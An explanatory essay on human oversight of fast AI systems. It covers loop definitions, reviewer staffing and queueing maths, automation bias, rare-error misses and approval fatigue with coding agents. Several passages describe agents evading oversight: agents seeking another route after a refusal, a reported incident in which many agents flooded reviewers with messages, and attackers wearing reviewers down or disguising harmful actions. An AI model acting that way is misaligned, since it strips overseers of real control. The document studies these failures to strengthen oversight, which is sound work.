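# Human oversight of fast AI systems: why people cannot review every decision, and where they must stay involved

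## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping people able to direct, check and correct a system that would otherwise act by itself. Banks, hospitals and public offices already use AI to assess payments, help read diagnostic tests and sort applications. More organisations are also running agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many of these systems make decisions too quickly for people to check each one. The usual reassurance is that there is a "human in the loop", but engineers, lawyers and vendors use that phrase for very different arrangements.

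The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat runs a control loop: it measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) connects the phrase "human in the loop" with Sheridan's older idea of human supervisory control, in which operators program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself closes the loop. Sheridan's operator did not approve each action, but most people who now ask for a human in the loop mean the stricter sense, in which a person does.

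### Three arrangements

A bank's payment-fraud filter, for example, is software that scores every card payment or transfer by how likely it is to be fraudulent and treats any payment above a certain score as suspicious.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. A bank's fraud filter, for example, would only make recommendations, and no payment would go through until an analyst released it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The filter would block suspicious payments at once, and an analyst could review a block afterwards and reverse it, as in the example given by the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026). With a human in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits the bank uses the filter, and can withdraw it. The head of fraud prevention might restrict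 it to transfers above a certain sum, set the blocking score and switch it off after a week of poor results, all without reviewing individual payments. This arrangement can be combined with either of the other two. A fourth label, "out of the loop", describes systems that run without human intervention. The portal would limit these to narrow tasks with little effect on anyone's rights, such as regulating a building's air conditioning.

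In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by whether there would have been a decision without that person. If not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the system produces its decision anyway and the person can only prevent or change it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Suppose one bank holds each payment until an analyst approves it, and another pays after ten minutes unless the analyst objects. The two screens might look the same, but when the analyst goes to lunch, the first bank's payments stop and the second bank's go through. Older scales of automation rank systems by how much authority the machine has, which places these two set-ups on neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux object that such a ranking hides a difference in kind.

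One system can combine several oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to interfere, though a person may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. A bank could hold large transfers for an analyst and let small card payments through with no one watching. We can therefore say whether a human is in the loop only for a particular kind of decision.

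Published definitions also differ. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts intervention during a system's design as part of being on the loop, whereas datos.gob.es says that people in command set purposes and limits. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić's (2025) example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but under the definitions above, that researcher is in the loop. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it keeps people "in command" unless the company also says what those people do.

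### Where people can act in the life of a system

The arrangements describe a system that is already running. People make choices about it long before that, and some of those choices reach much further than any approval of a single payment. For the bank's filter the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | What a person can decide | What one such choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to filter payments automatically, and which kinds | Every payment of those kinds |
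| Design | Which past payments the filter learns from, which details count, which score triggers a block | Every payment that the filter scores |
| Testing | How many missed frauds and wrongful blocks the bank will accept | Every payment after release, if the testers can still demand changes |
| Release | Whether to start, wait, or begin with a small share of customers | Every payment in that share |
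| Operation | Whether to release or refuse a payment, or to pause the filter | One payment, or all payments until the restart |
| Complaint | Whether to lift a block and compensate the customer | One customer, unless staff pass the pattern on |
| Revision | Whether to change the score, the data or the purpose, or to withdraw the filter | All later payments and no earlier ones |

Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, and someone lowers the blocking score so that the filter stops 0.2% of them instead of 0.1%. That one decision blocks another 1,000 payments every day, while an analyst's decision to release a payment affects only that payment.

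Much of the early human work is easy to overlook. As datos.gob.es points out, people decide which data to collect, what to discard and how to label the rest, and a model learns from the result. Somebody at the bank, or at its supplier, has to mark past payments as fraudulent or legitimate. If they were too quick to mark payments from one country as fraud, the filter will repeat the mistake on new customers. The European Commission therefore wants organisations to test and document data sets at every step from planning to deployment, including for systems bought from others.

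When an organization buys a system from someone else, design also continues after the supplier has finished its work. Baum and Laux use the terms of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, in which the provider develops a system and the deployer uses it. The deployer has its own cycle of designing, operating and inspecting, which runs inside the longer period for which the provider remains responsible. For example, a bank makes a design choice when it sets the blocking score on a purchased filter that the supplier finished months ago.

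Whom a correction can help depends on when it is made. Baum and Laux distinguish between real-time intervention, periodic review after the event, and limits that people set in advance and revise with experience. Only real-time intervention can change the decision at hand. If the filter blocks a customer's rent payment on Monday, an audit of the logs on Friday is too late to prevent that customer's rent from being late, but it may spare other customers the same problem.

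The drawback of acting early is that the people who choose the blocking score influence millions of payments but know nothing about any one of them. The analyst influences only one payment, but can find out that the customer is paying a hospital bill on holiday. Because early and late choices draw on different knowledge, it is not obvious that more human involvement in the early ones can make up for less in the late ones.

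### What a reviewer needs

Putting a person in the loop does not by itself provide a check. Baum and Laux note that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on a checklist from the European Union's data protection supervisor, says a reviewer must have authority, competence, independence, time and information. If independence counts as part of authority, that leaves four conditions.

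The first is usable information. An analyst who can see the customer's past payments and the reason for the flag can form a separate opinion, but can do little except agree if shown only a score of 87. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, expects the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. It treats a decision as fully automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it.

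A human reviewer needs enough time to examine a decision, and needs it before the decision takes effect. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can influence the decision before the organisation applies it. However carefully an analyst studies a payment, the review has no effect if the money has already left.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. The ICO's draft guidance, as summarized by the law firm Burges Salmon, requires training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A good fraud investigator who does not know that the fraud filter handles a new type of payment badly will wrongly trust it on those payments.

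The remaining condition is authority to change the result, which depends on more than formal permission. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) of the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), operators must also be able to act without fear of repercussions. An analyst who is allowed to release held payments will learn not to do so if a manager questions every release.

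How much of each condition a reviewer needs depends on the stakes. EDPS (2026) asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter forms elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues (2024) instead list understanding of the system, self-control, power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. Intentions are missing from the earlier list, but they matter because an analyst who earns a bonus for a short queue may have enough information, time, skill and authority and still approve payments without checking them properly. Even a well-placed reviewer may tire of repeated requests or come to trust the machine too readily.

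An old-fashioned alarm system shows how the conditions fail together. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The detector worked, but the short message it sent to the monitoring office did not specify exactly where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day and had no supervisor with him. French alarms never summon the fire brigade automatically, so he had to telephone a guard, who had to make a six-minute climb to the attic. The guard went up the wrong staircase into the neighbouring building. The employee then rang his manager instead of the brigade and could not reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. A human was in the loop throughout, but the detector alone would have done better with a direct line to the fire station.

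### From a stop button to a conversation

Set-ups also differ in how much they let a reviewer change. Chiodo and colleagues classify them formally using oracle machines, a tool from the theory of computation. An oracle machine runs by itself but at certain points sends a query to an outside source, the "oracle", and continues with the answer. In their version the oracle is a person. The classification depends on whether the machine ever makes a "real query", one at which the computation can branch and after which more than one final output is still possible. The person can also halt the machine at any query, but a halt does not count as an output.

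In "trivial monitoring", the machine produces a result from the input alone, without really consulting the person, who can only let the result through or stop it. For example, a route planner presents one route, which the driver takes or ignores.

In an "endpoint action", the machine sends the person exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. For example, a route planner offers a fast route, an economical one and a reliable one, and the driver picks one. The machine prepares a question *q*(*x*) from the input *x*, and the person answers it according to a function *f*, so the whole arrangement computes *f*(*q*(*x*)). Computer scientists call this a many-one reduction.

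"Involved interaction" has no fixed limit on the number of real queries, and each answer can shape the next question (a Turing reduction). For example, the driver says she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and may end by suggesting the train.

A company could advertise any of these as having a human in the loop. The classification also does not fully match the distinction between the gate and the switch. For Baum and Laux, an analyst who must sign off every payment, and can only approve or halt it, is a gate and therefore in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would call the same analyst a trivial monitor and place her on the loop. The disagreement is over whether stopping counts as a result. Stopping hardly counts as one for a route planner, but a refused payment clearly does for a customer at a till, so the formal scheme probably underrates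 the stop button in a bank.

The paper acknowledges another limit, which is that in computational terms, twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are equivalent to one choice from a list of all the combinations of answers. That list has 2²⁰ entries, more than a million, and no person could use it. The paper also warns that it is harder to show how much a person contributes to a set-up than to show that the set-up contains one. For example, a designer can have the machine ask a person what 1 + 1 is, or ask a serious question and then ignore the answer.

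Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person has more chances to spot a problem and to bring in human values. They concede that it is also the least predictable set-up and can fail in the most complicated ways. Although it gives a person the most influence, it is the least practical form of involvement for a fast system such as a payment filter, where a conversation about each payment would take minutes while the customer waits at the till.

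### The claim and the gap in it

Because of this difficulty, many people think per-decision review, in which a human checks every output or action, is impractical for systems that make many decisions quickly. They conclude that people must stay involved in designing these systems and in impact assessment, a documented examination of whom a system may affect and how, which is done before the system is used and repeated when it changes.

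A footnote in the European Commission's 2019 text describes human intervention in every decision cycle as "in many cases … neither possible nor desirable". The main text adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. It also recommends impact assessments in proportion to the risk.

Whether people can review every decision is a question of capacity, which one can check by counting decisions and reviewers. Even if they can't, it does not follow that they must stay involved in design and assessment. If analysts cannot read every payment, the bank could also slow the payments down, hold back only the riskiest, have a second program check the first, or stop using the filter. Someone has to choose among these options, so in a thin sense people are always involved in design. But the intended claim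 is that human work in design and assessment protects people about as well as a working check on each decision would, or at least better than the alternatives.

That needs a separate argument showing that designers can foresee the errors a good reviewer would have caught, or that somebody will notice them soon enough to correct them, and that the people who find them can get the system changed. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable where agents act too fast and at too large a scale for real-time or later review, but they leave the full case for further work. Green (2022), on whom both Chiodo and colleagues and Kandikatla and Radeljić draw, argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. He would rely less on individual reviewers and more on institutions, which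 broadly fits the second half of the claim. But an impact assessment can lend a bad system the same false legitimacy if the people writing it lack information, time, competence or the authority to change anything.

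## How many decisions can people review in the time available?

A person may be unable to check a decision before it takes effect because there are more cases than the reviewers have time for (volume), or because the decision must take effect before even a reviewer with a single case could respond (latency). A bank can ease a volume problem by hiring more fraud analysts, but this doesn't help with latency because adding analysts doesn't reduce the time needed to read a single payment.

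### Counting the reviewers

For volume, the arithmetic is short:

reviewers = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

Productive minutes are the minutes a reviewer spends working on cases, excluding breaks, training and meetings. Suppose the bank sends all of its million daily payments to analysts, each payment takes two minutes to review, and each analyst has 360 productive minutes a day. The bank then needs about 5,556 analysts on duty every day, including weekends. If each analyst works five days out of seven, it must employ about 7,778, before allowing for holidays and illness.

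Reviewing only 1% of the payments takes 56 analysts. A random 1% would contain, on average, only 1% of the filter's mistakes, so the bank would want software to choose the payments most worth reviewing, but then no analyst would see a mistake that the software ranks as safe. The bank might instead review only the payments that the filter blocks. If the filter blocks 0.1% of a million payments, reviewing them takes six analysts. Lowering the blocking score until the filter blocks 0.2% raises the number to 12, so whoever sets the score also sets the analysts' workload, perhaps without intending to.

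The time allowed for each review matters just as much, and a manager can easily shorten it on paper. Cutting it from ten minutes a payment to twelve seconds reduces the number of analysts the bank needs from 27,778 to 556, but twelve seconds is hardly enough to open a customer's past payments.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the same constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs at the depth the institution requires, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Naito divides *L* into triage (working out what kind of statement the output is and which standard applies), judgment, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. A bank that timed only the judgment would therefore hire too few people, because its reviewers also have to triage cases and write to customers. Naito describes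 the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. To use it, an institution would have to estimate *C* from its own records by finding the workload at which its reviewers' errors begin to rise.

### Why the queue grows before everyone is busy

The minimum given by the staffing formula is too low in practice because the formula treats cases as if they arrived at even intervals. If three payments reach one analyst together, two have to wait, and the analyst can't use earlier idle minutes to catch up. For an analyst who handles 30 cases an hour on average, the simplest queueing model gives a mean time per case, including both waiting and review, of 1/(30 − arrivals per hour) hours. This model assumes that arrivals are random and independent, that review times vary randomly around the average (following an exponential distribution), and that the analyst takes cases in order.

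| Arrivals per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Mean time in the system | Cases that take more than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 85% |
| 30 or more | 100% | grows without limit | in the end, nearly all |

Going from 24 to 29 arrivals adds about a fifth to the work but makes the average case take six times as long to finish. At 30, the analyst can in theory exactly keep up, but the queue never settles at a stable length because the analyst can't make up the time lost when no cases are waiting.

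The last column matters for the bank that pays after ten minutes unless an analyst objects. At 24 payments an hour, more than a third of the payments go out before the analyst has finished reviewing them, even though the analyst has a fifth of the working day free. The bank might not notice these unfinished reviews, whereas if it held every payment for approval, waiting customers would complain.

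A large team that shares one queue needs proportionally less slack, since some analysts are often free when others are busy. A common rule of thumb in queueing theory sets the number of spare reviewers at about the square root of the number that the formula gives, which means about 75 on top of 5,556, but seven or eight on top of 56. The rule assumes that cases arrive independently, and fraud cases often don't. When a criminal tries out thousands of stolen card numbers in one evening, the queue fills just when careful review would be most useful.

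### Decisions that cannot wait

Latency also limits review, because a person has to notice a case, understand it, decide and act before the decision takes effect, and the case may first wait in a queue. In *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (Kennesaw State University, 2021), Bill Franks contrasts a doctor who confirms a cancer diagnosis before surgery, where the decision can take days or weeks, with a self-driving car that constantly has to choose whether to accelerate, brake or turn. Even a supervisor assigned to a single car could not approve each of its choices in time.

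Suppose a person needs two seconds to see an alert, understand it and press a key, which would be quick for anything that takes thought. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in that time. A trading program that had to respond to each price change within a thousandth of a second could have made 2,000 decisions, so trading firms need limits that people set in advance. People defending a computer network may have minutes instead of seconds, but they also need longer to investigate. If malicious software doubled the number of infected machines every minute, an analyst who studied the first alert for ten minutes before disconnecting the machine would by then face 1,024 infected machines.

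Whether an organisation can give people more time to review a decision depends on what happens during the delay. A bank can hold a large transfer for an hour, and the worst result is usually an annoyed customer. A self-driving car can't safely wait for a reviewer, because a delay in braking can cause a crash. In network defence, an automatic system could disconnect a suspect machine at once and let a person decide later, with more time, whether to reconnect it. Some healthy machines would go offline for a while, though, and in a hospital that may do more harm than good.

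Sometimes an opponent determines how much time people have to review decisions. Franks imagines a country under attack by a swarm of autonomous drones. The country could not defend itself if a person had to approve every shot, so even governments that prefer to keep a person in the loop might feel forced to give that up. The example is hypothetical, but the same pressure exists wherever the faster party wins. Franks sees the main danger in decisions that combine high impact, speed and volume. Automated choices about which offers to show on a website are also fast and frequent, but mistakes there do little harm.

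### Volumes in practice

Content moderation, in which platforms remove posts that break their rules, gives an idea of how many decisions real systems make. According to IT-Online, the video platform TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads. That implies around 37 billion uploads, or about 400 million a day. If a person looked at each upload for 30 seconds, TikTok would need more than 550,000 reviewers working every day. Checking only the removals, about two million a day, would take around 2,840 reviewers.

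TikTok's automated systems detected and took down 178,014,154 of the removed videos, or 97%. The company reinstated 8,838,710 videos after another review, equal to 4.8% of the removals. That percentage leaves out wrongful removals that nobody reviewed again and harmful videos that stayed up, so it is not an error rate.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the European Union in the second half of 2025, including comments, advertisements and product listings as well as videos. Global Dating Insights reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review. That leaves roughly 7 million items, or 38,000 a day, which would occupy about 210 people at two minutes per item. A large company can easily afford a team of that size, but the team would see only the items the automated system passes on.

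Much of the remaining human review happens after a user complains. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply. The platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the share of errors among all decisions is probably much lower. If reviewers spent two minutes on each appeal, the appeals alone would take 5.5 million hours. Out-of-court bodies, which are more independent, reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

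Agents inside a single organisation can also produce more than people have time to review. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a July 2026 incident, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 583 hours, or 97 working days for one reviewer with six productive hours a day. Short messages might take less than 30 seconds, but long files would take far more. A reviewer reading items one by one could also miss what several of them mean together, and there are 719,400 possible pairs among 1,200 agents.

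### When reviewers fall behind

Oversight saturation occurs when cases arrive faster than people can examine them properly, so the excess passes without real scrutiny. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents work together. Gradient Institute prepared the framework for Australia's industry department.

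An overloaded office seldom stops work. Naito observes that reviewers keep approving cases and reporting the same throughput, and from outside, the institution still seems to function. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's decisions in some period are wrong, and its analysts catch 80% of them. Volume then doubles, and errors double with it. The analysts have half as long for each case, and their catch rate drops to 40%. They still catch 800 errors, so a manager who tracks only that number would see no change, but they now miss 1,200 instead of 200.

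If an institution does nothing about an overload of decisions, each one gets a thinner review. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Overloaded reviewers may also rely on signs such as an applicant's reputation or employer, which puts newcomers with good work at a disadvantage.

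Hiring more reviewers lets an institution review each decision as thoroughly as before, as long as it can find and train them quickly enough. If the bank's payments grew by 30% a year, it would need 12,206 analysts after three years, up from 5,556. A bank with steady business might well manage with modest hiring. Hiring enough reviewers is harder for software teams whose agents write pull requests faster than colleagues can read them.

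The remaining option is to cap submissions, as arXiv did in October 2026. arXiv is an online repository where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators look at each paper before it appears. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that the effort of writing used to limit how many papers one person could submit, and that this limit may no longer hold because of AI tools. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. September submissions therefore grew by roughly 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

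Each submitter may now send up to two papers a month. The Insider (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who send in many poor papers. He adds in ITHome's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) that these papers delay the review of good ones by days or weeks, much as the queueing model predicts for a system close to capacity.

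The cap applies to whoever uploads the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns uploading. The total can also keep rising, because the cap limits the number of papers per person but not the number of people. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap, which seems fair.

Naito argues for a stricter version, in which the institution verifies each submitter's identity and also fixes the total review time per week, so that reviewers never have to rush. But if submissions keep growing by 40% a year and review time stays the same, after five years the institution can admit less than a fifth of them, and it has to decide openly who waits. Naito considers this better than a hidden decline in quality, since people can at least contest an explicit rule. The United States patent office, for example, adopted a limit on the number of claims per application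 in 2007 and rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge. A court can hardly limit how many lawsuits people file each month, and a bank cannot ration its customers' card payments. A company that runs its own agents can limit submissions much more easily, by starting fewer agents.

### Whether faster tools remove the limit

Better tools could make review faster. A tool might gather the customer's history, highlight what is unusual and draft the letter, cutting each review from two minutes to 30 seconds. The bank would then need 1,389 analysts instead of 5,556. But if a person needs those 30 seconds to think about the payment, any further reduction would leave too little time to think.

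Growth in the workload also erodes the saving. Naito calculates that multiplying capacity by a factor *κ* postpones overload by ln *κ* / ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth of the workload and capacity otherwise stays flat. With growth of 30%, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by 11.4. An institution could do a good deal in eleven years, so the formula implies that good tools help more than Naito's general argument suggests. The delay is shorter where growth is steeper. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years, and at that pace doubling capacity postpones overload by about nine months.

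Defenders of the tools can answer that the tools will keep improving too. If review capacity grows by at least the same percentage each year as the workload, reviewers will not become overloaded. Naito doubts that capacity can keep up, because the number of human reviewers does not grow that fast and an AI system that checks other AI systems needs checking itself. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because people can test an automated checker on a sample of cases, and a useful sample need not grow in proportion to the volume. That may be a sensible arrangement, but people would no longer review every decision, and the quality of oversight would depend on how good the checker is.

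A more accurate system can still make more errors in total if it handles enough additional decisions. In an example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

The reply is strongest in two situations that Naito leaves outside the argument. If an institution controls its caseload, as a hospital may when its medical staff use AI for diagnosis, reviewers with better tools may well keep pace. If a mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, as with a sum or a formal proof, nobody needs to read every output. Neither condition helps when a decision is needed faster than a person can react. If a car has half a second to brake and its driver needs two seconds to react, a tool that prepares the decision instantly still leaves the driver a second and a half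 too late.

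## Do reviewers catch the errors they are asked to catch?

Even if the bank has enough analysts to give every held payment a full two minutes before the money moves, it still doesn't know how many frauds they stop. That depends on their catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a check stops. An organisation can rarely work this out from its own records, because a missed fraud looks the same in the log as a legitimate payment. Researchers therefore plant a known number of errors. They also have to count false alarms, since an analyst who blocks every payment has a perfect catch rate.

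### Accepting a plausible answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two errors it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst lets a fraudulent payment through because the filter scored it low. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the analyst refuses a legitimate one because the filter flagged it.

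In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six small tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into their file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the checks that came with the task in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed those checks but broke a written requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, change it or question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

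Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, and their average confidence was nearly as high as when they had fixed it. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing in the successful tasks (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore easily reward those who missed more defects.

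More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Seeing a failure may also have made participants more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

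The experiment had no group that reviewed the same code without an AI agent, or believed that a colleague had written it. Some defects were hard to find, and the share participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The 61% they missed therefore measures how well review worked, but not how much automation bias contributed to the misses.

Reviewers can also go wrong by trusting the machine too little. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experienced graders to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the machine's, which they later said was unachievable. On reflection they preferred to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students the machine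 had put just below the pass mark. The researchers did not measure how many errors the graders caught. But a reviewer who redoes all the work to avoid automation bias loses the time the machine was supposed to save.

### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. After practice and two rounds in which half the cells were cancerous, one group classified 12 rounds of 80 images, with only 10% of the cells cancerous. The students knew the percentage before each round and got no feedback. At 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses became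 less common and false alarms more common.

The students may still have been paying attention. When 10% of cells are cancerous, someone who calls every cell healthy is right 90% of the time. For "cancerous" to be the better guess, what the student sees in the image must be more than nine times as likely in a cancerous cell as in a healthy one. If one case in 1,000 were a target, the ratio would have to exceed 999. That threshold makes sense if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold should drop to about ten, but a reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible won't lower it.

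Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. The average student caught 48.9%, so a majority of three such reviewers would catch 48.4%. When Epping and colleagues pooled the students' real judgments, the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose as the number of judgments per image increased from one to seven. An organisation could instead stop a case whenever any one of three reviewers objects. That would catch 87% if the reviewers erred independently, but it would catch fewer in practice because rarity pushes all of them towards the same answer. It would also add false alarms.

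The effect depends partly on how an organisation sets up the work. In a second experiment, 290 people labelled cell images for prizes on the platform DiagnosUs. One cell in five was cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on those. When one in five of the known images also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the known images did, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The researchers also asked some participants for probabilities instead of a yes or no, averaged nine answers per image and corrected the averages for their tendency to be too low. With one in five known images cancerous, this method had a miss rate of about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 3%.

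A bank could copy part of this by slipping known frauds into the queue and immediately telling analysts whether they caught each one. The analysts would probably have a harder task than the students did, because far fewer than 10% of the bank's payments are fraudulent.

### Repeated requests for approval

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. Agents easily cause it because many ask before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a known problem with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Some gave up because the prompts contained too much information, so longer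 explanations may not help. Agents also look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so a careful reviewer may have to refuse much the same thing several times.

Many users go further and stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in the file to run, but the prompt doesn't show that code.

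Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A company whose policy requires staff to approve every action may therefore have much less review than it thinks.

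Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down on purpose, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

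### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of manual approval with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers, who knew the project only as a coding study, worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead.

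The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second barrier after the automated check would have raised the number of stopped commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so in this test people did little to make up for what the check missed.

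Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. People also learn from 50 harmless prompts in a row that danger is rare, and the experiment can't separate that effect from fatigue.

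Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. People, who catch 13.6%, would stop about one of the ten, while the automated check, which catches 89%, would stop about nine. If a person needs ten seconds per prompt, stopping that one action takes nearly 28 hours of review. At the 5% catch rate from the later part of long sessions, people would have to review 20,000 actions to stop one dangerous one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation is unsafe but points out that the check still misses 11%. If a company's agents took a million actions a day with the same share of dangerous ones, the check would miss 110 dangerous actions daily.

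There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure holds elsewhere. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer with months of work on the same computer might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. With this many testers, chance would shift the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the ranking would probably stay the same even if reviewers had better conditions, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

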